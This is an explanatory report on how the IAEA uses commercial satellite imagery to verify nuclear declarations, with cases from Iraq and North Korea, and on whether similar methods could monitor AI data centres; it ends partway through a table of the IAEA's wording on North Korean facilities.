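# How the IAEA Uses Satellite Images in Nuclear Safeguards, and Whether the Same Could Be Done for AI Data Centres

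## Background on nuclear safeguards, satellite images and AI data centres

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna linked to the United Nations, checks that states do not use their civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. Since 2001 it has had its own team of analysts who check states' reports about their nuclear sites against satellite images. Some researchers propose the team as a model for monitoring the large data centres where companies train and run advanced AI, if governments ever agree to rules for that work.

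### What safeguards verify

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that a state does not use nuclear material (mostly uranium and plutonium) or nuclear technology to make weapons. Their main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Five parties to the treaty count as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). It accepts these safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

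Much of the daily work resembles an audit. The state reports what material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the reports with the facility's records, then count and measure the material. They can measure a random sample instead of every item. The IAEA's basic formula for the sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items in the group, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that somebody would have to tamper with to collect the amount of material in question. If a store holds 200 identical containers and a diverter would have to empty at least 10, inspectors have to check 42 for a 90 per cent chance (β = 0.1) of picking at least one emptied container. The formula assumes that they recognise an emptied container whenever they measure one.

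This checks whether the declaration is correct, but it cannot test whether the declaration is complete, because N comes from the state's own list. If the state keeps more containers in a building it never reported, no sample of the 200 listed containers will include them.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

For two decades the IAEA put most of its effort into checking that states' declarations were correct. It inspected declared material at declared facilities and judged each facility separately. In 1991 it uncovered a hidden nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. That July the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities.

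Von Knebel says in *Case Study*, a history of safeguards written with AI standards in mind, that Iraq had in theory been fully compliant by the standards of 1990. This is hard to defend as a statement of law, since Iraq had to declare everything to the IAEA, whose Board found it in breach. But it fairly describes what inspections could test at the time.

In December 1991, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for hidden facilities; it needed information about where to look. Some of this would have to come from outside, including from the press and other states' intelligence services. Blix granted that these sources might have ulterior motives, but he thought refusing their information would be a worse mistake, provided the IAEA examined all of it critically.

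At the end of 1993, the IAEA's staff began developing reforms to safeguards. The most important change that needed no new legal authority was to evaluate the state as a whole instead of judging each facility separately. For the reforms that did need new authority, the Board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that brings an Additional Protocol into force must declare more about its nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. This includes short-notice visits, known as complementary access, which inspectors can use to resolve a question about a declaration, among other purposes.

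History supports the view that the IAEA may check completeness even where no Protocol is in force, although a few states have argued otherwise. The negotiators of the original model agreement rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state had reported, and the Board asked the IAEA to verify completeness in South Africa in 1991 and in North Korea in 1993, years before the Protocol existed. The Protocol gives the IAEA better tools for this. Without it, the IAEA has to rely on instruments such as special inspections, which it may request when the information from the state is not adequate.

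The IAEA's yearly conclusions show the difference. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. For 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A June 2026 statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) again gave 75 states, with evaluation still under way for 63 others. Almost thirty years after the Protocol, the IAEA draws the broader conclusion for well under half of the states it covers. Blix conceded that no safeguards system could show with certainty that a state had no undeclared activities, so even for these states analysts can report only that they looked for signs of such activities and found none.

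### Three streams of information

The IAEA reaches these conclusions through state evaluation, a continuing review of everything it knows about one state. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams that feed it:

- what the state provides, whether by obligation or voluntarily;
- what the IAEA collects itself, mostly through inspections and other work in the field;
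- everything else, including news reports, scientific papers, commercial satellite images and third-party information, meaning what one state tells the IAEA about another.

According to Krawec, the system's strength comes from comparing the streams of information with one another. Suppose a state reports that a uranium mine is closed, but a satellite image then shows fresh heaps of waste rock and lorries on the access road. The IAEA now has a specific question to put to the state and, under an Additional Protocol, perhaps a reason to visit, although the image does not establish that anyone is mining uranium.

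Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in the IAEA article *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, list four routine uses of satellite images. Analysts use them to check that the information states supply is accurate and complete, to plan field work, to follow changes at known nuclear sites and to identify possible undeclared activities. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to a video at its safeguards symposium reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That year it also carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The images average about 15 per state, though they are unlikely to be spread evenly because nuclear activity varies so much between states.

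### What satellites record

Most of these images are optical. An optical sensor records reflected sunlight in the visible and near-infrared range, producing an image much like a photograph taken from straight above. The sensor needs daylight and a clear sky. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly 15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Older or less sharp images are free through services such as Google Earth and the European Sentinel programme.

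Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A satellite can combine echoes from many points along its path to imitate an antenna far longer than anyone could launch, which is why the technique is called synthetic aperture radar. Radar images take more training to read than photographs. Metal structures and the edges of buildings tend to look bright, and smooth surfaces such as calm water look dark.

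Thermal sensors record the heat that surfaces give off. They can help with verification because working equipment gets warm, so a thermal image can suggest whether a plant is running, while an optical image may show only that it exists. But thermal images are much less sharp than optical ones. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as unusually fine for a thermal satellite. The Federation expects a data centre's roofs, cooling units and substations to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

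Those 3.5 metres are the sensor's resolution, the length on the ground that one pixel covers. Dividing an object's width by the resolution gives the number of pixels across it. The table shows the results for a cooling fan 2 metres wide and a building 300 metres long.

| Resolution | Fan, 2 m wide | Building, 300 m long |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm (sharp commercial optical) | just under 7 pixels | 1,000 pixels |
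| 50 cm (commercial optical) | 4 pixels | 600 pixels |
| 3.5 m (HotSat-2, thermal) | less than 1 pixel | about 86 pixels |
| 10 m (Sentinel-2, free optical) | one fifth of a pixel | 30 pixels |

At a resolution of 50 centimetres, the fan is a small round blot, which an analyst can recognise mainly because it sits in a row of identical blots. At 30 centimetres its shape is clearer. It is not visible in a 10-metre Sentinel-2 image, because each pixel averages the light from 100 square metres and the fan covers only about 3 of them. The building is still easy to see, so free images like this one can show that somebody is building something large, but an analyst needs paid images to work out what it is.

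Revisit time is the interval between one opportunity to image a place and the next. Cloud lengthens it for optical sensors. If a satellite passes every five days and cloud hides the site on half of the passes, it captures a usable image every ten days on average. These images would miss a lorry that comes and goes between them, but construction lasts long enough to appear in many. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation, and even 18 months would yield about 55 clear images at that rate.

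### A data centre from the outside

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. The Federation's guide concentrates on the largest class, "hyperscale" sites with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Their most prominent feature is the data hall, a very large building with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or pale to reflect heat. The hall holds the racks of servers and chips, which are hidden once the roof is on. From above, the hall could be mistaken for a warehouse, but a building of that size with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

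The equipment around the hall is more informative. Electricity usually arrives at a substation, which in the United States is typically an open concrete lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers. Backup generators, often diesel, appear as regular rows of thin rectangles close to the hall. Some sites also generate their own main supply, often with gas turbines, which are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Cooling towers appear as rectangular blocks with big circular fans on top. Chillers look more like shipping containers, and those that release heat directly into the air have many smaller fans.

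An outside observer may therefore be able to see where power enters a data centre and where heat leaves it, even though the computers stay hidden. There are many exceptions. Substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors, the power plant may be many kilometres away, and a substation next to the data hall may supply a neighbouring site. Some of Amazon's designs may show no clear cooling equipment.

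The size of an AI data centre can be given in megawatts or H100-equivalents. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures how fast a site can draw electricity. Large data centres typically need tens to hundreds of megawatts, and the first gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) sites are now emerging. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that does the relevant calculations twice as fast counts as two.

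Power and computing capacity are related but not interchangeable measures of a data centre. One H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a megawatt could run at most about 1,400 of them, and fewer in practice because the servers, network and cooling also need power. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the same megawatt supports more computing every few years. Analysts can try to estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, but they need some knowledge of the chips inside to turn that into an estimate of computing.

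### Why AI proposals aim at hardware

An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere, and training methods spread as ideas do. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of them. Hardware is therefore the part of AI development that most resembles nuclear material, and verification proposals treat it that way. Krawec, who takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI", suggests a confidential inventory of the chips, servers and other equipment in each data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no body has the power to demand such lists.

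The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. Chips that train an advanced model can also do ordinary commercial work, so finding them does not show what they are used for. An inventory would also miss any data centre not listed in it. Nuclear safeguards had the same problem in Iraq, where the discoveries of 1991 showed that inspecting only declared sites was not enough.

Analysts already disagree about whether satellite images can do for data centres what they do for nuclear sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical images cannot show chips, but maintains that they can verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.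 It recommends them as one element of verification in future international agreements, citing the IAEA's imagery team as precedent. Neither side claims that an image can count chips, but they disagree about how much a verifier could do with what images do show. The IAEA uses images as one source among several, alongside declarations and inspections. An AI agreement would have to create its own system of declarations and inspections, and until it did, verifiers would have to rely far more on images.

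## The IAEA's imagery team and how it works

The IAEA worked with overhead pictures for about a decade before it had its own team to analyse them. During the 1990s, high-altitude American U-2 aircraft photographed sites in Iraq for its inspectors. An official who had worked on those inspections recalled in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by an American national laboratory, that the pictures helped even at sites the inspectors already knew, because the inspectors could use them to plan their next visit. The IAEA's own analysts later used such pictures to propose further Iraqi sites that could have supported a weapons programme. Iraq had to accept the flights because it had lost a war, but anywhere else the IAEA would need images that it could buy.

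### From feasibility studies to a permanent team

In March 1994 the Director General's advisory group on safeguards recommended that the IAEA assess whether commercial satellite photographs would be useful, feasible, affordable and acceptable. The Board of Governors had already looked at satellite images of North Korea in 1993. King's College London began researching the use of commercial images for safeguards in 1994 with the Jülich research centre and the University of Bonn. The British and German governments paid for part of the work.

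In *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, Jasani, Richter and colleagues studied images of known nuclear sites, including Iraq's Tuwaitha complex, Israel's Dimona reactor and Sellafield in the United Kingdom. The French SPOT satellites then had a resolution of 10 metres and the American Landsat satellites 30 metres, while Russia sold images with a resolution of about 2 metres. The researchers warned that satellite observation needed to be combined with information from other sources.

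The group also had a political reason for wanting commercial images. The United States had given the IAEA information from its spy satellites about hidden facilities in Iraq, but the IAEA could not analyse such material in detail, and using it elsewhere could cause serious political trouble. The IAEA could examine commercial images itself. Blix made a similar case to the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1995. He thought it unreasonable for the IAEA to do without information that anybody could buy, and preferred to get it from several sources or from an international satellite agency.

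Ikonos, launched on 24 September 1999, took much sharper images than earlier commercial satellites and was the first with a resolution of better than a metre. According to *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by IAEA staff, the IAEA considered its images suitable for safeguards because of this resolution. Somewhat coarser images can also be useful. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) cites work by the Princeton researcher Hui Zhang, who could identify major nuclear facilities and follow their operation in declassified spy images with a resolution of about 1.8 metres.

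In January 2000 the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate published *IAEA Safeguards* (Andersson, 2000), a detailed plan for an imagery unit. Andersson, a consultant at a Swedish satellite-image company, proposed a staff of four with a budget of about 1.5 million dollars a year. They would buy about 240 images a year and work through three cases a week. He priced a team of three at 0.9 million dollars and a larger operation with five at 1.7 million.

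Andersson did not settle whether the IAEA should have one imagery unit or several. The IAEA divides its inspectors into operations divisions, each responsible for certain states, and restricts the circulation of what those states report. A single imagery unit would be cheaper and would pool experience, but it would handle confidential information from every division. Separate units would avoid that problem but would duplicate staff. He advised the IAEA to run pilot projects before choosing.

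The IAEA set up an in-house Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001, according to Pabian. *Satellite Data Dissemination Policy and International Security* (Onoda and Rama, 2006) says its laboratory opened in 2002. Several member states supported the early work, and from 2004/2005 the IAEA's regular budget included money for images, so the laboratory no longer depended on voluntary contributions to buy them. By 2016 the State Infrastructure Analysis Section did this work, which its head, Karen Steinmaus, described in *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016). The IAEA's information analysts work in the Division of Information Management, which serves the rest of the Department of Safeguards. Another section of the division collects and evaluates news, scientific papers and other open sources.

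### Staff, money and images

In 2022 the IAEA had 858 safeguards staff, a regular safeguards budget of €152 million and another €26 million in extra contributions. These figures cover all safeguards work, including the imagery team's. The number of images the team acquires is a better guide to how its work has grown. The figures to 2023 come from *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a review by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

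| Year | Commercial satellite images acquired |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 556 |
| 2018 | 936 |
| 2019 | 1,951 |
| 2020 | 1,264 |
| 2021 | 1,786 |
| 2022 | 1,795 |
| 2023 | 1,768 |

The 2023 total is about seven times what Andersson planned for. The IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications that year, so it acquired about 56 images for every 100 verifications. The 2025 figures give more than 90 images per 100. Image counts are a rough measure, because a small picture of one building counts the same as a wide view of a mining district.

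The team can also work quickly in an emergency. The Department of Safeguards began collecting images of Japanese nuclear sites on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, the same day an earthquake struck Japan and set off the Fukushima nuclear accident. Quevenco reports that it had 157 images by the end of May, but 130 of them were donated through a crisis service. In ordinary times, the team is limited by money and analysts' time. The official interviewed by PNNL wanted every inspector to be able to visit a facility "virtually" before travelling there, but said that the IAEA could neither afford recent images of every facility nor analyse them all.

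Lafitte and colleagues single out one supplier, the American company Planet, which had more than 180 satellites in orbit by 2021. Its daily PlanetScope images let the IAEA follow activity at selected places, although they are less sharp than the best commercial images. The paper also includes images from the satellite operators Maxar, Airbus and ICEYE, which suggests that analysts know their products but does not establish which of them have contracts with the IAEA.

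### What the law allows

The IAEA does not need a state's permission to buy a picture of its territory from a foreign company. The United Nations General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing do not require the consent of the state being photographed. Images from governments come under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, which provides that members should give the agency information they judge helpful to it.

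The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more detail to compare with satellite images. Article 2 requires a state to describe every building on a nuclear site and to give the location, operational status and estimated annual capacity of its uranium mines. Article 4 sets the terms for complementary access. Andersson regarded the Protocol as the legal basis for using open sources to look for undeclared activities. This slightly overstates its role, because its text never mentions satellite images and the IAEA also studies images of states that have no Protocol, including North Korea.

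A state can contest the IAEA's interpretation of an image. Under Article 4, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before it draws a conclusion. It must also give the state this chance before it requests a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. If inspectors do come, the state may arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

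A state can also question the credibility of an image's source, which is easier when the image came from a rival government. North Korea claimed in 1993 that the United States had fabricated the intelligence against it, and Jasani and colleagues saw the whole dispute as a reason for the IAEA to obtain information independently. Commercial images weaken this objection but don't remove it, because most satellite companies are still subject to a government's licensing rules.

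### From a question to a finding

Andersson laid out how a request should pass through the unit, using an invented country, Alphaland, as an example. He wrote before the unit existed, so this is a proposed design, though its main uses for images are close to those that IAEA staff later described.

The case begins with newspaper reports that Alphaland has built a large nuclear site, partly underground, in its northern provinces. Most sources place it in an area of 30 by 30 kilometres around a town called Alphaville. Using such reports to tell image analysts where to look is called cueing. The analysts first search the IAEA's image archive and find nothing on the area. They then check what the satellite companies have in stock and order two images. One is a SPOT image from January 1999 with a resolution of 10 metres, which they choose because it is recent and fairly sharp. The other is a coarser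 Landsat image from the previous spring, which also covers a second suspected location about 100 kilometres away.

Analysts choose a sensor according to what they need to find out. According to Lafitte and colleagues, a resolution of 10 metres is enough to detect the construction of a large nuclear complex, while a resolution finer than half a metre lets analysts measure heights and volumes and tell different kinds of containers apart. Near-infrared images can show vegetation damaged by pollution or a gas release, as well as damp on the roof of a disused workshop.

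The images of Alphaland arrive within 48 hours. An analyst then matches points such as bridges and road junctions to a map, so that every pixel has a position on the ground and images from different dates line up. This takes a day. Adjusting the contrast to make features easier to see takes a few more hours. Andersson wanted the IAEA to adjust the contrast itself, because a person who knows nuclear facilities will bring out different details than a general image specialist would.

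To interpret the images, the analysts then use software to find patches brighter than their surroundings, which may be disturbed soil or large roofs, and inspect each patch by eye. Near a village north-east of Alphaville they find two complexes of unusually large buildings, each complex about 500 metres square. They also find a bright area that may be rock from underground digging, and an airfield with a 1,200-metre runway. In the older image the runway was only about 800 metres long and there were few signs of buildings. Much of the work must therefore have happened in less than a year.

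Radar allows a more sensitive comparison when a satellite passes through almost the same position twice, because software can then compare the two sets of echoes wave by wave. Undisturbed ground returns nearly the same pattern both times. Digging or traffic changes the pattern, even where the two radar images look identical to the eye. A related method can detect the ground sinking or rising by a few centimetres, or by a few millimetres in ideal conditions. Lafitte and colleagues list detecting underground facilities among this method's uses.

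Andersson's fictional analysts infer from these findings a "strong possibility" that Alphaland is building a nuclear site, although they cannot tell what kind. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because nothing they found is specific to nuclear work. A mine or a military base could have the same airfield, large buildings and heap of rock. Only the newspaper reports indicate that the site is nuclear. The images do show that somebody built something large and unusual in the reported place at roughly the reported time, which is enough to justify asking about it.

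Andersson's workflow has no separate step in which a second analyst checks the first one's reading, although he wanted inspectors and image analysts to work in joint groups. A second reading would be worthwhile because analysts can misidentify buildings. Pabian discusses several such mistakes, including a cotton mill in Syria that was taken for a uranium enrichment plant and the round foundation of a hotel in Iran that was taken for the base of a reactor.

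The analysts mark what they identify on an overlay, a labelled layer over the image, and file it with the maps and notes in a dossier. Colleagues can use the dossier in the state evaluation, and the IAEA can show the overlay to the state concerned. In the Alphaland case, the IAEA invites the government to explain the site and meanwhile orders sharper images from two companies, because the area is often cloudy and one company might fail to get a clear view. Inspectors who visit a site can take the images on a laptop. Their notes and photographs go into the archive, where the next analyst can compare them with newer images.

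### A building missing from the declaration

Most checks start from a state's declaration. Quevenco describes analysts using satellite images to draw up site plans that record buildings and structures. Suppose that a state with an Additional Protocol declares a research reactor site with 24 buildings and attaches the required map. An analyst lays the map over a new image with a resolution of 50 centimetres and ticks off each building. The image also shows a 25th building, 40 metres long and 20 metres wide, which measures 80 by 40 pixels and is easy to spot.

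This may not yet be an inconsistency, because the state draws the boundary of the site, and an ordinary building just outside it may not need to be on the list. The Protocol does count certain nearby installations as part of the site, such as waste stores that serve the reactor.

The date of construction also matters, because each year's update is due by 15 May and covers the previous calendar year. If the builders started in February 2026, the state does not have to include the building until May 2027, but if they finished in August 2025, it should have been in the May 2026 update. The analyst therefore checks older images. If the last clear image without the building is from November 2025 and the first with it is from February 2026, the building could date from either year. Free Sentinel-2 images might narrow the gap, since even at 10 metres per pixel the building would cover four pixels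 by two, and a new roof often differs in brightness from bare ground.

Now suppose the older images do show a finished roof in August 2025. The analyst looks for clues to the building's purpose, such as a new power line, a ventilation stack, cooling equipment or a second fence. A shed with none of these is more likely to be used for storage, but the image cannot rule out other uses. The finding then goes into the state evaluation, where it is considered alongside other information. An inspector who visited the reactor that autumn may remember the building, or trade data may show that the state recently imported equipment for handling radioactive material.

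If the question remains open, the IAEA puts it to the state. The state may answer that the building stores maintenance equipment and that somebody forgot to add it to the map, and send a corrected version. The IAEA can accept this or ask for complementary access. It normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if its inspectors are already inspecting the site. Inside the building, they can look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which could show that somebody had handled nuclear material there even if the room is now empty.

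### How analysts learn what to look for

To recognise an undeclared facility, an analyst has to know its signature, the visible or measurable features that point to a particular kind of plant. Lalitha Sundaresan and Chandrashekar Srinivasan in Bangalore and Bhupendra Jasani of King's College London tried to work out a signature for uranium mills, which extract uranium from ore and turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Jasani had worked on the feasibility study of the 1990s. The three published their work in the bulletin of ESARDA (2015), the European association for safeguards research.

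Earlier researchers had tried to identify mills by colour. Each material reflects different wavelengths of light in its own proportions, so in principle a sensor that records many narrow bands of wavelengths could recognise the chemicals at a mill. A team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested this on Australia's Ranger mine. The team could identify only the mineral magnesium chlorite and heaps of sulphur, which the mill used to make acid. It concluded that such data could not distinguish uranium processing from the processing of copper, zinc and several other materials.

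Sundaresan and colleagues used the shape and order of the equipment instead. They examined 11 known mills in eight countries, mostly on Google Earth, and compared the images with published descriptions of each plant. After crushing the ore, a mill dissolves the uranium with acid or alkali (leaching), then separates the liquid from the waste rock in a series of large round settling tanks. It then purifies the solution and finally turns the uranium back into a solid.

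The settling tanks were the best clue. They were visible at 10 of the 11 mills, and those at Sweetwater in the United States were reportedly inside a building. All 11 mills showed some sign of leaching, such as tanks, an acid plant or smoke from heating. Purification was harder to see because much of the equipment was indoors, often in a row of identical buildings. The resulting rule is to find the settling tanks first, then look for leaching equipment before them in the process and purification equipment after them.

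Copper plants can pass this test too, since some of them use the same three steps. But they usually work on a much larger scale, and they often recover the metal with electric current in a long, recognisable building that uranium mills lack. An analyst who finds such a building, or a smelter, can rule out a uranium mill.

The rule is plausible, but its error rate is unknown. The researchers derived it from known uranium mills and worked through only one alternative in detail, copper, even though they describe zinc and vanadium processing as very similar. They also left out mills that leach ore only in open heaps. A blind test on a mixed set of plants would show how often the rule leads to a wrong identification.

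They went on to estimate how much uranium a mill could produce. In rounded form, their equation is

P = 22.5 × G^0.458 × N^0.956 × (D²)^0.562

where P is the capacity in tonnes a year, G the percentage of uranium oxide in the ore, N the number of settling tanks and D their diameter in metres. (The paper defines the last term as the area of a tank, but its published results follow only from the square of the diameter.) The Turamdih mill in India has three tanks 13 metres across and uses ore with 0.034 per cent uranium oxide. The equation gives 244 tonnes, against an official capacity of 190, an overestimate of 28 per cent.

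The estimate was within 26 per cent of the official capacity for 10 of the original 11 mills, but 61 per cent too high for the eleventh, Krasnokamensk in Russia. The errors would probably be larger for other mills, because the researchers had fitted the equation's four constants to these 11. Turamdih is the only new case that ESARDA published. The estimate also needs the ore grade, which no image shows and which the researchers took from published figures.

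### Automation

Software already helps analysts line up images, compare them pixel by pixel and find differences. It is less clear how much of the interpretation it can take over. Parada and colleagues describe help with processing satellite images as one of the more achievable near-term uses of machine learning in safeguards. They think it could give human analysts a second opinion, but they don't give error rates.

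The main obstacle they identify is a shortage of examples. A program learns to recognise a type of facility from many images in which an expert has marked it. Ordinary satellite images are plentiful, but there have been few secret nuclear plants, governments withhold some of the relevant images, and the next state to hide a plant may build it differently. Marking the images also takes time from the experts the software is supposed to relieve.

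Another difficulty is the number of changes that satellite images can show. *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, describes a 2018 trial by Sandia and the satellite company BlackSky, separate from the IAEA's own work. Over two weeks in May, the team requested 33 images of an industrial plant under construction and received 26, six of them within 25 hours. They wrote a program to detect changes between images from different satellites. With older images added, they had fewer than 50, but these contained thousands of changes, including moving cars, cranes and buses, and the team analysed only a fraction. The program could point out things a person had missed, but somebody still had to decide which changes mattered.

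Even a fairly accurate program would leave analysts with many false alarms to check. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of images that showed nothing of interest, it would raise nearly 90 false alarms a year with the supply of images at its 2023 level. That may be acceptable if the program helps catch a hidden plant, but each alarm would take an analyst's time, and careless checking could lead the IAEA to question a state without good reason.

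Analysts need to be similarly careful with images sharpened by software. Maxar sells images that it has processed from a resolution of 30 centimetres to an apparent 15. This can make objects easier to recognise, but the satellite did not record the added detail. Analysts should therefore check the original image before relying on a feature they see in the sharpened version.

### Forged images

Andersson was already concerned about forgery in 2000 and distinguished three ways to falsify a satellite image: altering pixels to remove an object, moving an object to the wrong position, and changing the date to hide what was there on a particular day. Changing the date requires no skill in image editing and could mislead the IAEA just as badly. In the missing-building example, a false date could move the building from one year's declaration to the next.

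Altering official pictures is an old practice. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish agency that edited aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields. Generative AI makes convincing alterations easier, and they warn that a state could use it to hide its own activities or incriminate another state. The IAEA has also named fake information in open sources as a risk of generative AI. Parada and colleagues suggest training software to spot signs of manipulation. This may help with crude forgeries, but a forger who has the same software can keep adjusting an image until the software no longer flags it.

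Andersson's main safeguard was to check a sample of the images against images of the same place bought from a second company. This remains a strong defence, because a forger would have to alter several companies' products consistently, along with earlier and later images in which the same building should appear. He also wanted IAEA staff to make unannounced visits to suppliers and reprocess some of the raw satellite data themselves. A state that learned which places the IAEA was photographing would learn which places it suspected, so Andersson wanted only a few people at each supplier to know who the customer was.

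## North Korea, watched from space without inspectors

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors saw American spy-satellite images of two sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, and it follows the country's nuclear programme mainly through satellite images.

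### Plutonium that did not match the declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared several facilities at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 90 kilometres north of Pyongyang. They included a small graphite reactor and a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, which could dissolve the reactor's spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, while a bomb needs several kilograms.

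Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and sent the traces for analysis. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up again shows how long ago the separation took place. After t years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom is

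Am/Pu = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

if one ignores the much slower decay of the americium itself. One year after separation there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. The samples had several different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea presented as coming from the same work.

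The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. A 1994 IAEA report still listed inconsistencies between North Korea's initial report and the agency's findings. Reprocessing leaves a highly radioactive liquid waste that might have settled the question, because inspectors can estimate from its volume and composition how much fuel went through the plant. To do that, they needed to find the rest of the waste.

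### American images before the Board

The United States had images of two likely waste stores near the laboratory. One was an older site that North Korea had covered with soil and trees. The other was a building that appeared to have two levels in images taken during construction, before workers heaped earth around the lower one. To inspectors who visited in 1992, the building looked single-storey, and their hosts denied that it had a basement. The older images were essential because neither a new image nor a walk around the outside would have revealed the lower level.

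On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both places. Later that month the Board saw the American images and the sampling results in a closed meeting, and called on North Korea to grant access. The IAEA had never before sought a special inspection against a state's wishes.

North Korea replied that the sites were military and unconnected to nuclear work, and that the IAEA had no business acting on intelligence from a hostile country. Even governments with no sympathy for North Korea had reason to be uneasy, because the United States chose which images to hand over. If a few pictures from an intelligence service were enough to trigger an inspection, a state could also use the IAEA to look inside a rival's military bases.

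The IAEA's Statute gave it a legal basis for accepting the images, but its better argument was that the case did not depend on them. The agency had already found the inconsistency through its own samples, and the images only suggested where the missing waste might be. A visit could have proved the United States wrong. North Korea's objection would have been much stronger if the Board had treated the images as proof of a violation rather than a reason to inspect.

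On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), the Board found on 1 April that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, and reported the country's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but did not admit inspectors to the two sites. In spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting the IAEA take measurements that the agency could have used to reconstruct the reactor's history.

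That October, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, which froze five facilities and postponed the question of the waste. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze until December 2002. That month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korea disabled the equipment monitoring its facilities. Inspectors returned in July 2007 and stayed until April 2009, but never carried out the special inspection.

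In March 2023, the IAEA saw in satellite images that someone had cleared the soil and vegetation from a radioactive waste store north of the laboratory, exposing tanks for liquid waste and compartments for solid waste. This sounds like the older of the two sites from 1993, although the IAEA does not say so. If it is, the Americans were right about what was buried there.

### What the IAEA says it can see

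The IAEA now buys its images of North Korea from commercial suppliers, using money that some member states give on top of the regular budget. Its analysts know what most of the older buildings at Yongbyon are for, which they would not know at an unfamiliar site, because North Korea declared most of the facilities there in 1992 and inspectors worked among them for years. But North Korea has never declared the newer light water reactor or any enrichment plant.

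The IAEA words its findings cautiously. In its 2024 report, the agency states that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating, how it is designed or what it is for. The table pairs some of the IAEA's wording with the visible signs. The quotations come from the 2024 report, Director General Grossi's September 2025 speech (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*) and his March 2026 speech, as quoted by India Strategic (2026).

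| Facility | Visible sign | The IAEA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW graphite reactor | Discharge of cooling water | "likely continues to operate" (Grossi, September 2025) |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | Almost continuous operation of its steam plant | "consistent with reprocessing" (Grossi, September 2025); operation "was observed" (India Strategic, March 2026) |
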